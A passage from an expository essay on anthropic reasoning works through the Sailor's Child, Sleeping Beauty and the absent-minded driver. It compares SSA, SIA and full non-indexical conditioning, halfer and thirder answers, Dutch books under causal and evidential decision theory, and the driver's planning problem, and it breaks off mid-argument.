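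He also proves, more generally, that under SSA alone, companions who each use a class containing only their own kind will generally disagree, and that they can restore agreement by using one class that includes both kinds. In the Sailor's story, you and your mother would then both have a credence of 2/5 in heads. But before your mother knew whether she would have a child, her credence in heads would have had to be 4/7, which is strange for a fair coin. It would be that high because heads means fewer children, which makes a random member of the class more likely to be her.

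When we use SIA and SSA together, the size of the reference class cancels, because SIA multiplies by it and SSA divides by it. Any class that includes everyone who could have had your evidence therefore gives 1/3.

### Full non-indexical conditioning

Neal accepts the answers that SSA and SIA give together but thinks both assumptions are ad hoc. He replaces them with full non-indexical conditioning (FNC). Under FNC, you condition on everything you know, including every memory, except indexical information, which takes words such as "I", "here" or "now" to state. You therefore condition on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists, but not on that person being you.

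An example shows why the rule needs all the details. You are one of an unknown number of subjects in an experiment, and your prior gives each number from 1 to 20 the same probability. Alone in a room, you toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject recorded this sequence, the probability that you are the sole subject is 0.9% and the probability of 20 subjects is 6.9%. Neal finds these figures wrong, partly because the particular sequence shouldn't matter. If you also condition on your age, your hair colour, your school and your opinion of rice pudding, the chance that a given subject fits the whole description is tiny, so the chance that somebody fits it is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects. The probability of n subjects becomes n/210, which is 0.5% for one subject and 9.5% for 20. Ordinary indexical reasoning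 from "I was recruited" gives the same result.

Something similar happens with the Sailor's children if you don't know which port you live in. Let ε be the probability that any given child of his fits your description. Somebody fits it with probability ε after heads and 2ε − ε² after tails, so the probability that you are an only child is

ε / (ε + 2ε − ε²) = 1/(3 − ε).

| Your description | ε | Only child |
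|---|---|---|
| "A child of the Sailor" | 1 | 1/2 |
| One random detail, like a coin toss | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Three such details | 1/8 | 0.348 |
| A lifetime of memories | Almost 0 | 1/3 |

The program of Di Lavore and colleagues returns 1/3 without a lifetime of memories because the Sailor has at most one child in A, so the port alone identifies you. They remark that living in A rather than B doesn't affect the answer. If line 4 named no port, however, the program would return 1/2.

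### A trillion ports

Suppose the Sailor visits n ports. On tails he has a child in every port, and on heads he has one child, in the port the guide lists first. OBSERVE(A ∈ ports) now leaves a weight of 1/(2n) on heads and 1/2 on tails, so you are an only child with probability 1/(n + 1). The random-draw program still gives 1/2 for any n.

With a trillion ports, FNC and SIA imply that you should be almost certain the coin landed tails. If you then find a birth register showing that the Sailor had only one child, and such registers are wrong one time in a million, on either view you should still think the register is a million times more likely to be wrong than right.

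Bostrom uses a case of this kind against SIA. Two cosmological theories are equally plausible on ordinary evidence, but one implies about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the first theory is a trillion times more likely. Almost no experiment would change his mind, because the chance of fraud, incompetence or bad luck is far greater than one in a trillion. Bostrom takes this "presumptuous philosopher" to show that SIA is false. FNC also leads to the philosopher's conclusion, as long as nobody else is likely to have exactly your memories.

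In the Sailor's story, the extreme figure seems right. Your mother would agree, since if the coin landed heads, she had a one in a trillion chance of being the woman he chose. In his reply to Bostrom, Neal extends this reasoning by distinguishing theories that disagree about the density of observers in the universe from theories that disagree about the universe's size.

His main example of density is a theory Marochnik published in 1983, in which planets like Earth can form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy. Suppose the zone holds a tenth of the stars, and a rival theory lets such planets form anywhere. If the two theories start at even odds, SIA shifts the odds to ten to one against the narrow theory. Astronomers then find that the Sun lies in the zone. This was certain under the narrow theory and had a one-in-ten chance under the rival, so the odds return to even. Under SSA alone, the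 odds would be even before the discovery and ten to one in favor of the narrow theory after it.

To decide between these verdicts, Neal imagines a dozen plasma beings in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true, who play the mother's part. Those in our Sun find a planet with people on it, count that against the narrow theory, and return to even odds when they learn where the Sun is. Neal compares this to finding a fish in an acidic lake, which is no evidence about whether the species also lives in other lakes. Defenders of SSA can make the plasma beings agree with them by putting the beings and people in one reference class. The beings then have to favour the narrow theory from the start, merely because they don't live on a planet. The same reasoning gave your mother a credence of 4/7.

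Some cases of density still trouble him. Someone might do a rough calculation that predicts a thousand Earth-like planets in the galaxy and a finer one that predicts a billion. If the two seemed equally credible, FNC would favour the second by a million to one before anyone had checked the arithmetic. Neal answers that real observers can interfere with one another. If intelligent species were very common, one of them would probably have colonised Earth or made itself known by now, and nobody would have your memories. In his simple model, the probability that someone with your memories exists is

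p · exp(−fpV),

where p measures how easily intelligent life arises and fpV is the expected number of species that would have interfered. This is greatest when fpV equals 1, so FNC stops favouring more life beyond that point.

The same correction works for the Sailor's Child. With a thousand ports, your chance of being an only child is 1/1001. But suppose each half-sibling would independently have had a 1% chance of contacting you by now, and nobody has. The chance of hearing from none of 999 half-siblings is about 0.00004, so the probability that you are an only child rises to about 96%.

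Neal gives less support for FNC when the theories disagree about the size of the universe. If one predicts 10²⁴ galaxies and the other 10¹², FNC favours the larger universe by a trillion to one, and he admits that no story about companions supports this. In the Sailor's problem, the woman in A exists even when her child doesn't, whereas a smaller universe lacks both the extra galaxies and any companions in them.

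He argues instead that our sense of absurdity is a poor guide here. We can judge theories about where eels spawn from what we know of other fish and ocean currents, but we have no comparable knowledge for judging in advance whether space is more likely to be large or small. So giving both theories the same prior is as arbitrary as giving the larger one a trillionth of the smaller one's, which Ken Olum had proposed to cancel the effect. A supporter of the smaller universe could also close the gap by adding a trillion similar universes to the theory. This defence weakens Bostrom's objection but gives no reason to believe the trillion-to-one odds. The last suggestion may even help Bostrom, since a rule that makes a theory a trillion times more credible for adding unobservable universes is close to what he objected to.

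### Credences that change on schedule

Stuart Armstrong raises a different objection in *Anthropics: Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC) is inconsistent*. In his example, there is either one copy of you or several, with equal probability. The copies start with identical memories and never communicate. Each then watches its own sequence of random bits.

Suppose there is either one copy of you or two. Before any bits appear, someone with your memories exists either way, so your credence under FNC that you are alone is 1/2. After k bits, the probability that a given copy has seen exactly your sequence is 1/2 to the power k, which plays the role of ε in the earlier formula. Whatever the bits turn out to be, your credence falls to 2/5 after one bit and 4/11 after two, and approaches 1/3. You therefore know at the start roughly how far your credence will soon fall, but under FNC you should not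 adopt the lower credence yet. This violates conservation of expected evidence, the principle that your present credence should equal the average of the credences you expect to have after learning something. Armstrong adds that your credence can rise again if the copies start to forget what they have seen.

Neal had explicitly set such cases aside. He applies FNC on the assumption that nobody else has exactly your memories, and estimates that the universe would have to be about 10^29,999,999,958 times larger than the part we can observe before a duplicate became likely. The Sailor's two children grow up in different cities with different mothers, so their memories never match. This is an adequate defence of his answer to the Sailor's Child, but a less adequate defence of FNC as a general principle, because "condition on everything you know" does not seem like a rule that should fail when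 somebody else knows the same things.

The failure arises because "someone saw a 0" and "someone saw a 1" can both be true if there are two copies. The announcements "1 to 4" and "3 to 6" about a die overlap in the same way, and there the right answer depended on how the speaker chose when both were true. To explain how one of two true observations came to be yours, we would have to say which copy you are, and FNC excludes that information.

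In *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, Armstrong argues that the other rules do no better. Suppose a machine duplicates you at once if a coin lands tails, but waits a minute first if it lands heads. SIA gives odds of two to one for tails during that minute and even odds afterwards. One reader replied that this is no violation, because being copied makes you lose the information that you are the original. This is a good reply, but it doesn't work for FNC, because nobody in the random-bits case is copied or forgets anything. Under SSA, you can make it less likely that a past coin toss landed heads by pulling a lever that will create more copies of you only if it did. Armstrong concludes that probability is not a coherent concept in such cases. His alternative, anthropic decision theory, is to specify the decision problem completely and work out what the agents should do. He presents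 it as a practical way to secure certain gains, but doesn't claim that it is the ideal decision theory.

### An observation like any other

Di Lavore and colleagues write that mathematically we can treat "anthropic" observations, such as the fact that you were born, "no differently from usual observations". They say anyone who answers 1/2 has left out line 4.

They are right that an OBSERVE line works the same way whatever it describes. The condition in line 4 is also an ordinary observation for your mother, who either has the Sailor's child or doesn't. But your own possible observations, that he has a child in A and that he has a child in B, are both true whenever the coin lands tails. Suppose you grew up without knowing which of the two ports you lived in. If you could observe only that the Sailor has a child, the program would give you a credence of 1/2 in being an only child. You could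 also see that learning your port's name would change that credence to 1/3, whichever port it was, which is a small case of Armstrong's inconsistency. To avoid it, your credence would have to be 1/3 already, and that requires either further details about you or a draw from the children who might have existed.

The answer is probably 1/3, but Neal's appeal to your mother supports it better than the program does. A halfer doesn't have to leave out any observation either, since OBSERVE(me = A) is as ordinary a line as OBSERVE(A ∈ ports). The two sides disagree about which variable you have observed, and treating all observations alike doesn't settle that.

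*The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropics* argues that the usual methods of anthropic reasoning fail to connect with standard selection effects in statistics. This complaint seems fair against SSA in the Sailor's case, because a statistician who writes `me ← uniform(ports)` should be able to say who drew the sample, and nobody drew one. It has less force against line 4, where the Sailor did the selecting by choosing which women would have his children.

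## Sleeping Beauty and the problem of representing today

The sailor's child knows which port they live in, so a program can condition on the sailor having a child there. Sleeping Beauty doesn't know what day it is, so a program for her problem needs a variable for today, but the story gives no rule for sampling it.

On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the wakings feel the same to her, and she knows the whole plan in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

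### Elga's 1/3 and Lewis's 1/2

Adam Elga, whose 2000 paper started the philosophical debate, argued for 1/3. When Beauty wakes, she may be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails situations are equally likely. Now suppose she learns instead that it is Monday. The experimenters wake her on Monday whatever the coin does, so they could just as well toss it that night. She would then be judging a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. This makes "heads and Monday" as likely as "tails and Monday", so all three situations have probability 1/3. Elga also pointed out that over many repetitions of the experiment, a third of the wakings would follow heads.

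David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday and that she has learned nothing relevant since, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once. He concluded that her credence should still be 1/2, with 1/4 for each of the tails situations. If she then learns that it is Monday, that rules out one tails situation, and her credence in heads rises to (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3.

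Both answers have an awkward consequence. When Lewis's Beauty is told that it is Monday, she thinks a fair coin will probably land heads, even if the experimenters have yet to toss it. Elga's Beauty lowers her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3 because she has woken up, which she was certain would happen.

Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends Lewis with a point from Marc Burock. If the toss takes place on Monday night, Beauty also learns from "it is Monday" that nobody has tossed the coin yet, which is why her credence in heads becomes 1/2. If the toss took place on Sunday, she doesn't learn this, and Zhang calculates 2/3. The calculation assumes a probability of 1/2 for "heads and Monday", so it cannot be an independent argument for that figure. Burock's point also creates a problem for halfers. If hearing "Monday" should bring her credence to 1/2 when the toss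 is on Monday night, and the two tails situations are equally likely, then ordinary conditioning requires her credence to have been 1/3 before she heard it. A halfer who accepts the point would have to let the answer depend on when the experimenters toss the coin.

### Two ways to draw today

We can draw today from the calendar and then observe that Beauty is awake:

```
1  coin  ← uniform{heads, tails}
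2  today ← uniform{Monday, Tuesday}
3  state ← case (coin, today) of
             (heads, Tuesday) ↦ asleep
             anything else    ↦ awake
4  OBSERVE(state = awake)
5  RETURN(coin)
```

Or we can draw it from the days on which she wakes:

```
1  coin  ← uniform{heads, tails}
2  today ← case coin of
             heads ↦ Monday
             tails ↦ Monday or Tuesday, probability 1/2 each
3  RETURN(coin)
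```

| | Today drawn from the calendar | Today drawn from her wakings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Validity | 3/4 | 1 |
| Credence in heads | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| The same, after adding OBSERVE(today = Monday) | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The left column contains Elga's figures and the right column contains Lewis's. Lewis's claim that Beauty learns nothing from waking is correct in the second program, where an OBSERVE line conditioning on her being awake would remove no probability. In the first program, the same line removes a quarter of the probability. Neither program's draw of a day happens in the story. If the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and nobody selects one of them to be today.

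Walleghem (2024), in *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty*, argues that Beauty should reason as if the present could be any time during the experiment, including when she is asleep. Suppose each waking lasts one hour and the experiment lasts 48. Beauty is awake for 1/48 of the time if the coin lands heads and 1/24 of the time if it lands tails, so being awake is evidence for tails and lowers her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. If tails led to N wakings on N days and heads to one, the same reasoning would give a credence in heads of 1/(N + 1), however long each waking lasted.

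To support this, Walleghem imagines a Prince who has lost track of the days walking into the laboratory. If he finds Beauty awake, his credence in heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/3. Beauty learns nothing about the coin from his visit, so her credence should apparently have been 1/3 before he came in. The Prince plays the same role as the mother in the Sailor's story, and a halfer can give the same reply, that he might have found Beauty asleep, whereas she could not have found herself asleep when the experimenters asked their question. Walleghem does consider a Beauty who knows when she is dreaming, which makes being asleep something she could notice. With one-hour wakings, her credence in heads while dreaming should be 0.505, slightly above 1/2, which balances the drop to 1/3 when she is awake. But this calculation still treats the present moment as a random one out of 48 hours, and a halfer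 has no reason to grant that.

Groisman (2008), in *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare*, argues that 1/2 and 1/3 are both right answers to Sleeping Beauty, but to different questions. He imagines a machine that tosses a coin many times, putting one green ball in a box for each heads and two red balls for each tails. The probability that it puts in a green ball on a given toss is 1/2, while the probability that a ball picked at random from the full box is green is 1/3. Groisman thinks a question put to Beauty at a waking is about picking a ball out. Zhang thinks it is closer to putting one in. He compares the thirder to someone who wins $1 on heads and $2 on tails, and who concludes that heads has probability 1/3 because a third of the winnings come from heads. The comparison is fair against anyone who relies only on the frequency of wakings. The ball example doesn't settle the matter,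 because the machine picks a ball from the box and nothing in Beauty's story corresponds to that.

*Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2024) likewise builds a separate probability space for each answer. It assigns the halfer's space to the experimenters, who know what day it is, and the thirder's to Beauty, and claims that she can reach 1/3 without any concept of self-locating belief (belief about where or when one is). That claim seems hasty, because choosing between the two spaces means deciding how to represent today, which is the self-locating part of the problem.

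### Runs and points

Halpern's *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* models the problem the way computer scientists model systems whose parts share no clock. A run is one complete history of the system, and a point is a run together with a time. The problem has two runs, one for each result of the coin toss, and each has probability 1/2. Sleeping Beauty wakes at one point in the heads run and at two points in the tails run. She cannot tell these three points apart, so they form an information set.

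The story supplies probabilities for runs, but Beauty's credence is about points. Two rules lead from one to the other:

- The Halpern–Tuttle rule, from earlier work with Mark Tuttle, divides the probability of each run among its points in the information set. Heads keeps 1/2.
- The Elga rule gives every point the full probability of its run and then rescales. Each point starts with 1/2, the total is 3/2, and heads ends up with 1/3.

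If the coin lands heads with probability β, the two rules assign heads credences of β and β/(2 − β). Halpern proves that the rules agree exactly when every run that is still possible passes through the information set the same number of times. They therefore agree whenever the agent knows the time, as in the Monty Hall problem and most ordinary cases.

He also argues that forgetting does not cause the problem. The same two runs describe a woman who forgets nothing but has no sense of time, and who hears that the experiment is over after one round if the coin landed heads and after two if tails, so she faces the same choice between rules.

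The gap between them can be very large. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, and Beauty wakes once after heads and 9,900 times after tails, then under the Elga rule she goes to sleep 99% sure of heads and wakes up 99% sure of tails. The sailor's child with many ports reasons in the same way, and there the mother agreed, so this result may be less absurd than it sounds.

Halpern uses the model to criticise Elga's step about Monday. The probability of heads given that it is Monday can differ from the probability of heads after *learning* that it is Monday, just as the contestant's chances in the Monty Hall problem depend on how she came to see a goat. To represent learning, he adds two runs in which the experimenters tell Beauty on Monday what day it is. When they tell her, both coin results are still compatible with what she knows, each of these runs contains one point she considers possible,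 and either rule gives heads probability 1/2. When they don't, the Halpern–Tuttle rule with equal shares gives her a credence of 2/3 in heads *given* that it is Monday. So she can agree with Elga that her credence in heads should be 1/2 after learning that it is Monday, without accepting 1/3 beforehand.

Halpern's claim that a Beauty who hears nothing about the day still gives heads 1/2 needs a correction. If the coin lands tails and the experimenters tell her the day on Monday, she still wakes on Tuesday, having forgotten, and hears nothing. If they tell her on Monday with probability α, the Halpern–Tuttle rule gives heads (1 − α)/(2 − α) when she hears nothing. This is close to 1/2 when they seldom tell her. It is 0 when they always do, as it should be, because hearing nothing would then mean that it was Tuesday. The correction does not affect the distinction between the two Mondays.

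### Double halfers and the coloured paper

Some philosophers, called double halfers, assign heads a probability of 1/2 on waking and still 1/2 after learning that it is Monday. They avoid both awkward consequences but have to give up conditioning. On waking, "heads and Monday" has twice the probability of "tails and Monday". Both are compatible with its being Monday, so conditioning would keep the ratio at two to one, but double halfers change it to one to one.

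Mikaël Cozic proposes replacing conditioning with a rule called imaging. Imaging moves the probability of each excluded possibility to the nearest remaining one, whereas conditioning rescales all the remaining probabilities. The 1/4 on "tails and Tuesday" therefore goes to "tails and Monday", which then has 1/2, the same as heads. Zhang objects that imaging suits real changes, such as removing balls from a box, and that the coin does not change between Sunday and Monday.

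In the sampling language, the double halfer rescales the heads and tails cases separately, then combines them. Applied to Monty Hall, this procedure wrongly gives each closed door a probability of 1/2. A double halfer can answer that the host chooses a door but nobody chooses which day is today, so the missing half of the tails case is not evidence against tails. This answer is reasonable, but it causes problems elsewhere.

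Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty adds a friend who rolls a die. If it lands odd, he shows Beauty a red sheet of paper on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday if she wakes that day. If it lands even, he reverses the colours. The coin and the die have four joint results, each with probability 1/4. Seeing red excludes only "heads and even", because after tails she sees red on one of the two days. If the three remaining results stay equally likely, her credence in heads is 1/3, and the same reasoning gives 1/3 if she sees blue.

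So a halfer who follows the Halpern–Tuttle rule says 1/2 with her eyes shut and 1/3 once she opens them, whichever colour she sees. Zhang replies that the events red and blue overlap, since each has probability 3/4, so the probability of heads before she looks is still 1/2. The arithmetic is right, but Zhang also grants that she should say 1/3 after she looks, which she always does.

A halfer can keep 1/2 by treating the present waking as a random draw from the wakings that actually occur, as Lewis's program does. Red is then certain after "heads and odd" but has probability 1/2 after either tails result, so the weights are 1/4 for heads and 1/8 + 1/8 for tails. The drawback is that the halfer must also accept Lewis's credence of 2/3 in heads on learning that it is Monday.

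Kai Draper and Joel Pust described how a bookmaker could exploit that credence of 2/3 to make Beauty lose money. Suppose, for illustration, that on Sunday he sells her a ticket for $15 that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. On Monday he tells her the day and sells her another for $20 that pays $30 if it landed heads. Both prices are fair given her credences when she buys the tickets, but she loses $5 however the coin lands. A thirder or a double halfer would refuse the Monday ticket.

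### What Beauty should pay for a ticket

Suppose that at every waking, Beauty can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. After heads she can buy one, and after tails she can buy two, both worthless. At what price p does she break even?

As of Sunday, always buying has a 1/2 chance of earning 1 − p and a 1/2 chance of losing 2p. The expected gain equals the expected loss when 1 − p = 2p, so the ex ante fair price is 1/3.

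Beauty's fair price for a ticket on waking depends on her credence and her decision theory. Under CDT, she counts one ticket, because her choice now doesn't affect what she does at the other waking. Under EDT, buying now is evidence that she also buys at the other waking, so she counts two tickets if the coin landed tails.

| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | (1/3)(1 − p) = (2/3)p, so p = 1/3 | (1/3)(1 − p) = (2/3)(2p), so p = 1/5 |
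| Halfer | (1/2)(1 − p) = (1/2)p, so p = 1/2 | (1/2)(1 − p) = (1/2)(2p), so p = 1/3 |

The correct calculation counts the second tails waking exactly once. A thirder who uses CDT counts it in her credence, and a halfer who uses EDT counts it in the consequences of her act. A thirder who uses EDT counts it in both places, and a halfer who uses CDT leaves it out. With N wakings after tails, the first two combinations both give a price of 1/(N + 1), which agrees with Sunday's judgement. The price is 1/(N² + 1) for the thirder who uses EDT and still 1/2 for the halfer who uses CDT.

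*Putting a Value on Beauty* (Briggs, 2010) turns this into a general result, which Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, restates. Let Cr(W) be a halfer's credence in a possible world W, N(W) the number of wakings in it, and X(W) the net gain there from accepting the bet once. Both of the well-behaved combinations accept a bet when

Σ Cr(W) · N(W) · X(W) > 0,

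and Briggs proves that an agent who bets this way is immune to Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a loss).

The other two combinations are not immune. Christopher Hitchcock's book works against halfers who use CDT. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 if the coin lands tails, and at each waking she pays $10 for one worth $20 if it landed heads. After heads she loses $15 and gains $10. After tails she gains $15 and loses $10 twice. Briggs's book works against thirders who use EDT. On Sunday, Beauty bets $15 on heads at even odds. At each waking she sells a ticket for $5 that pays its holder $25 if the coin landed heads, which matches her fair price of 1/5. After heads she gains $15 and loses $20, and after tails she loses $15 and gains $5 twice. Each book costs her $5 whatever happens. (The bets are exactly fair by her lights, so the bookmaker adds a few cents to make her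 want them.)

Zhang defends the halfer by rejecting CDT, arguing that it suits choices whose conditions are already fixed, whereas on Monday Beauty has not yet made Tuesday's choice. This misdescribes CDT, under which it matters only whether the present act influences the other one, and the drug prevents that influence. Zhang also suggests that Beauty could refuse to take part in the experiment if she hears about the bets. Refusing would save her money, but she would be refusing because she expects to choose badly.

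The bookmaker must not know more than Beauty does. In Hitchcock's example of a book that breaks this rule, a thirder pays $15 on Sunday for a ticket worth $30 on heads, then $20, only on Monday, for a ticket worth $30 on tails. She loses $5 however the coin lands. But if she knows he sells the second ticket only on Mondays, she can infer from his offer that it is Monday, and she should then refuse it. Hitchcock's test is whether the bookmaker could go through the experiment alongside her, sleeping when she sleeps and having his memory erased when hers is.

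### A book against evidential Beauties

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer drops this assumption and finds a Dutch book against Beauty if she follows EDT, whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

In his version she always wakes on both days and learns only the colour of her room. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday, the bookmaker sells her a ticket for $20 that pays $42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another for $24 that pays $33 if the second coin landed on "opposite".

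| Monday's room, then Tuesday's | Sunday's ticket | Tickets bought on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |
| White, black | −$20 | +$9 + $9 | −$2 |
| Black, white | −$20 | +$9 + $9 | −$2 |
| Black, grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. This excludes the bottom row. Each of the other three rows contains exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders agree that they are equally likely. Her credence in "opposite" is therefore 2/3. Under CDT the ticket is worth (2/3) × $33 = $22, so she won't pay $24 for it.

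Under EDT she also considers the black room. The two rooms differ only in colour, so buying in one is strong evidence that she buys in the other. She gains $9 twice if the second coin landed on "opposite" and loses $24 once if it landed on "grey". The expected gain is (2/3) × $18 − (1/3) × $24 = $4, so she buys.

According to Conitzer, her mistake is to judge the black-room purchase from a biased selection of cases. Buying in a black room loses money only in the bottom row, which a white room excludes. The policy of buying on waking loses an average of $3 across all four rows. An agent following an updateless version of EDT, the kind that leaves the dollar beside a full transparent box, would decide by that average and refuse to buy.

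A defender of EDT could deny that Beauty's choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other. Conitzer allows that this might be right if a brain scan had shown that separate regions handle white and black rooms, but the Dutch book only has to work in one version of the story, and we can suppose instead that the scan found colour to be irrelevant. It still works if Beauty is only 99% confident that she would choose the same way in both rooms. It also works without amnesia, since two women who cannot communicate, who reason alike and who share a bank account will lose the money in the same way. Conitzer concedes that the argument does not apply to cases like Newcomb's problem, where the act is evidence about the environment and not about another choice.

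### Why the bets do not fix the credence

A Beauty who pays 1/3 for her ticket may be a thirder or a halfer. The price she pays depends on both her credence and her decision theory, so we can infer one from it only by assuming something about the other.

The fair price also depends on the terms of the bet. Halpern distinguishes a bet that pays at every waking from one that pays once per experiment. If the ticket that pays on heads is settled only once, however often Beauty agrees to buy it, its ex ante fair price is 1/2. The problem specifies how often the experimenters question her but not how to score her answers.

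Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, shows that even a large difference in winnings can be misleading. In his game Three Awakenings, Beauty always wakes three times and each time presses a left or a right button. She receives $200 if she never presses right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. Always pressing left is therefore better than always pressing right. But suppose she uses CDT and assumes that she presses the same button at both other wakings. If that button is left, pressing right now raises her winnings from $200 to $300. If it is right, pressing right now raises them from nothing to $100. She therefore presses right every time and receives $100.

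In a variant, a coin starts this game with probability 99% and otherwise starts one that pays $100 for every press of the left button. A Beauty with the correct credence still always presses right, which earns $99 on average. One who has the probabilities backwards always presses left and earns $201 on average, but that doesn't make 1% the correct credence.

The problem here comes from coordination between wakings, so Conitzer looks at games that need none. In an additive game, what she does at one waking affects neither the number of wakings nor what she knows at the others, and her payments add up. In every such game, a thirder who uses CDT gets the highest ex ante expected payment, and no other combination guarantees this. For example, if the left button pays $3 at a heads waking and the right button pays $2 at a tails waking, a halfer who uses CDT expects $1.50 from left and $1 from right.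 She therefore always presses left and averages $1.50 per experiment, although she would average $2 by always pressing right.

This is probably the best argument for 1/3 that betting can provide, but Conitzer does not think it settles the matter. A halfer may say that once Beauty is awake, she should do what is best by her present beliefs, even if that differs from what looked best on Sunday. Supposing that Beauty cares only about the next few minutes and takes her winnings in chocolate would avoid this dispute, but would not decide between 1/2 and 1/3. Her price would equal her credence under either decision theory, so a halfer would pay 1/2 and a thirder 1/3, and each would consider her own price fair.

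### Is it the same problem as the Sailor's Child?

Di Lavore and colleagues call the Sailor's Child an equivalent formulation of Sleeping Beauty without some of its contentious points, and Neal also treats the two as equivalent. A waking corresponds to a child, and the day corresponds to the child's place in the guidebook:

| Sailor's Child, living in port A | Sleeping Beauty |
|---|---|
| The guide lists A first or second | Today is Monday or Tuesday |
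| OBSERVE that the Sailor has a child in A | OBSERVE that she is awake today |
| This deletes "heads, A second" | This deletes "heads, Tuesday" |
| Credence in heads: 1/3 | Credence in heads: 1/3 |
| After learning "A is first": 1/2 | After learning "it is Monday": 1/2 |

The right-hand column is the program that draws today from the calendar, so the match is exact for a thirder. The match cannot persuade a halfer, because the two draws differ. Exactly one port comes first in the guide, and a child can be unsure which one in the same ordinary way as the mother, whereas Monday and Tuesday both happen.

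The stories also differ in that the Sailor's two children are separate people with separate money. A child who buys a ticket at price p may take this as evidence that a half-sibling buys one too, but the half-sibling's loss costs the child nothing. The child's fair price therefore equals the child's credence under both EDT and CDT, and the 1/5 and the halfer's 1/3 in the betting table no longer apply.

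A more serious difference concerns how credences change over time. On Sunday, Beauty had a credence of 1/2 in heads and knew that she would wake. If her credence on waking should be 1/3, she knew on Sunday that it would fall whatever happened. Halpern points out that this violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that someone who knows they will assign a particular probability whatever they learn should assign it already. He proves that the Halpern–Tuttle rule respects such principles for agents with perfect recall. (His definition of perfect recall ignores repetitions of the same state, so Beauty has it in his simplest model, but not if she forgets the coloured paper she saw on Monday.) The sailor's child did not exist earlier and so has no previous credence to preserve. The mother does have one, but she could have learned something that would have raised it.

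Technicolor Beauty is a much closer match. The die corresponds to the guidebook and the colour of the paper to the port, and "a red sheet appears at one of my wakings" is as ordinary an observation as "the Sailor has a child in A". Whether the plain version belongs with these two depends on the rule for getting from coin results to wakings or children:

| Rule | Plain Beauty | Beauty who sees red | Sailor's child in A |
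|---|---|---|---|
| Elga rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Halpern–Tuttle rule | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Random draw from the actual wakings or children | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Someone who follows the Halpern–Tuttle rule can accept the mother's argument for 1/3 and still deny that it applies to Beauty, as long as nothing distinguishes one waking from the other. In a real laboratory, the two wakings would always differ in some way, even if only in the noise from the street, and that difference would have the same effect as the coloured paper.

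## The absent-minded driver as a game tree

The absent-minded driver's choices determine whether she faces the same situation a second time, whereas Sleeping Beauty's choices never affect how often she wakes. The driver's plan therefore affects her credence about where she is as well as her payoff. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the problem in 1997 and argued that a driver can choose the best plan before setting out, learn nothing unexpected on the road, and still want to change the plan.

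### The best plan before setting out

A driver on a motorway approaches two junctions that look the same. At the second, she cannot remember whether she has passed the first, so both junctions belong to one information set. In the version in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023), she gets 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving past both.

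```
junction 1 --continue--> junction 2 --continue--> 1
    |                        |
   exit                     exit
    |                        |
    0                        4
```

If she could tell the junctions apart, she would continue at the first, exit at the second and collect 4. As it is, her whole plan is one number p, the probability of continuing at any junction. She takes the second exit with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p², so the plan is worth

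4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the plan is worth 4/3. Without randomising, she could get at most 1, by always continuing.

### A change of mind at the junction

Suppose she adopts p = 2/3, drives off and comes to a junction. Over 300 such trips she would arrive at the first junction 300 times and at the second 200 times, so her credence that this is the first is 3/5. (This is the thirder's way of counting, applied to junctions.)

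She now asks which p would be best from here on. If she is at the first junction, p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If she is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Weighting these by her credences gives

3/5 · (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 · (4 − 3p) = 8/5 + 6/5 · p − 9/5 · p².

This is greatest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 at p = 2/3. So she wants to exit twice as often as she planned. But a driver who uses p = 1/3 at every junction averages 1 per trip, which is worse than the 4/3 she started with. She also had no new information to justify the change, because she knew before leaving home that she would come to a junction without knowing which one it was.

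She could instead look for a plan that she would not want to revise. If she plans to continue with probability q, her credence that she is at the first junction is 1/(1 + q), and the same calculation leads her to prefer p = (4 − 3q)/6. The two probabilities are equal only at 4/9. That plan averages 32/27, or about 1.19, per trip, which is about 0.15 less than the optimal plan.

### Controlling only the present act

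Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied, also in 1997, that a driver at a junction controls only what she does there. If she is at the first junction, she will make the second choice when she gets to it. If she is at the second, the first choice is already behind her. She should therefore assume that she continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, and compare the two acts open to her now:

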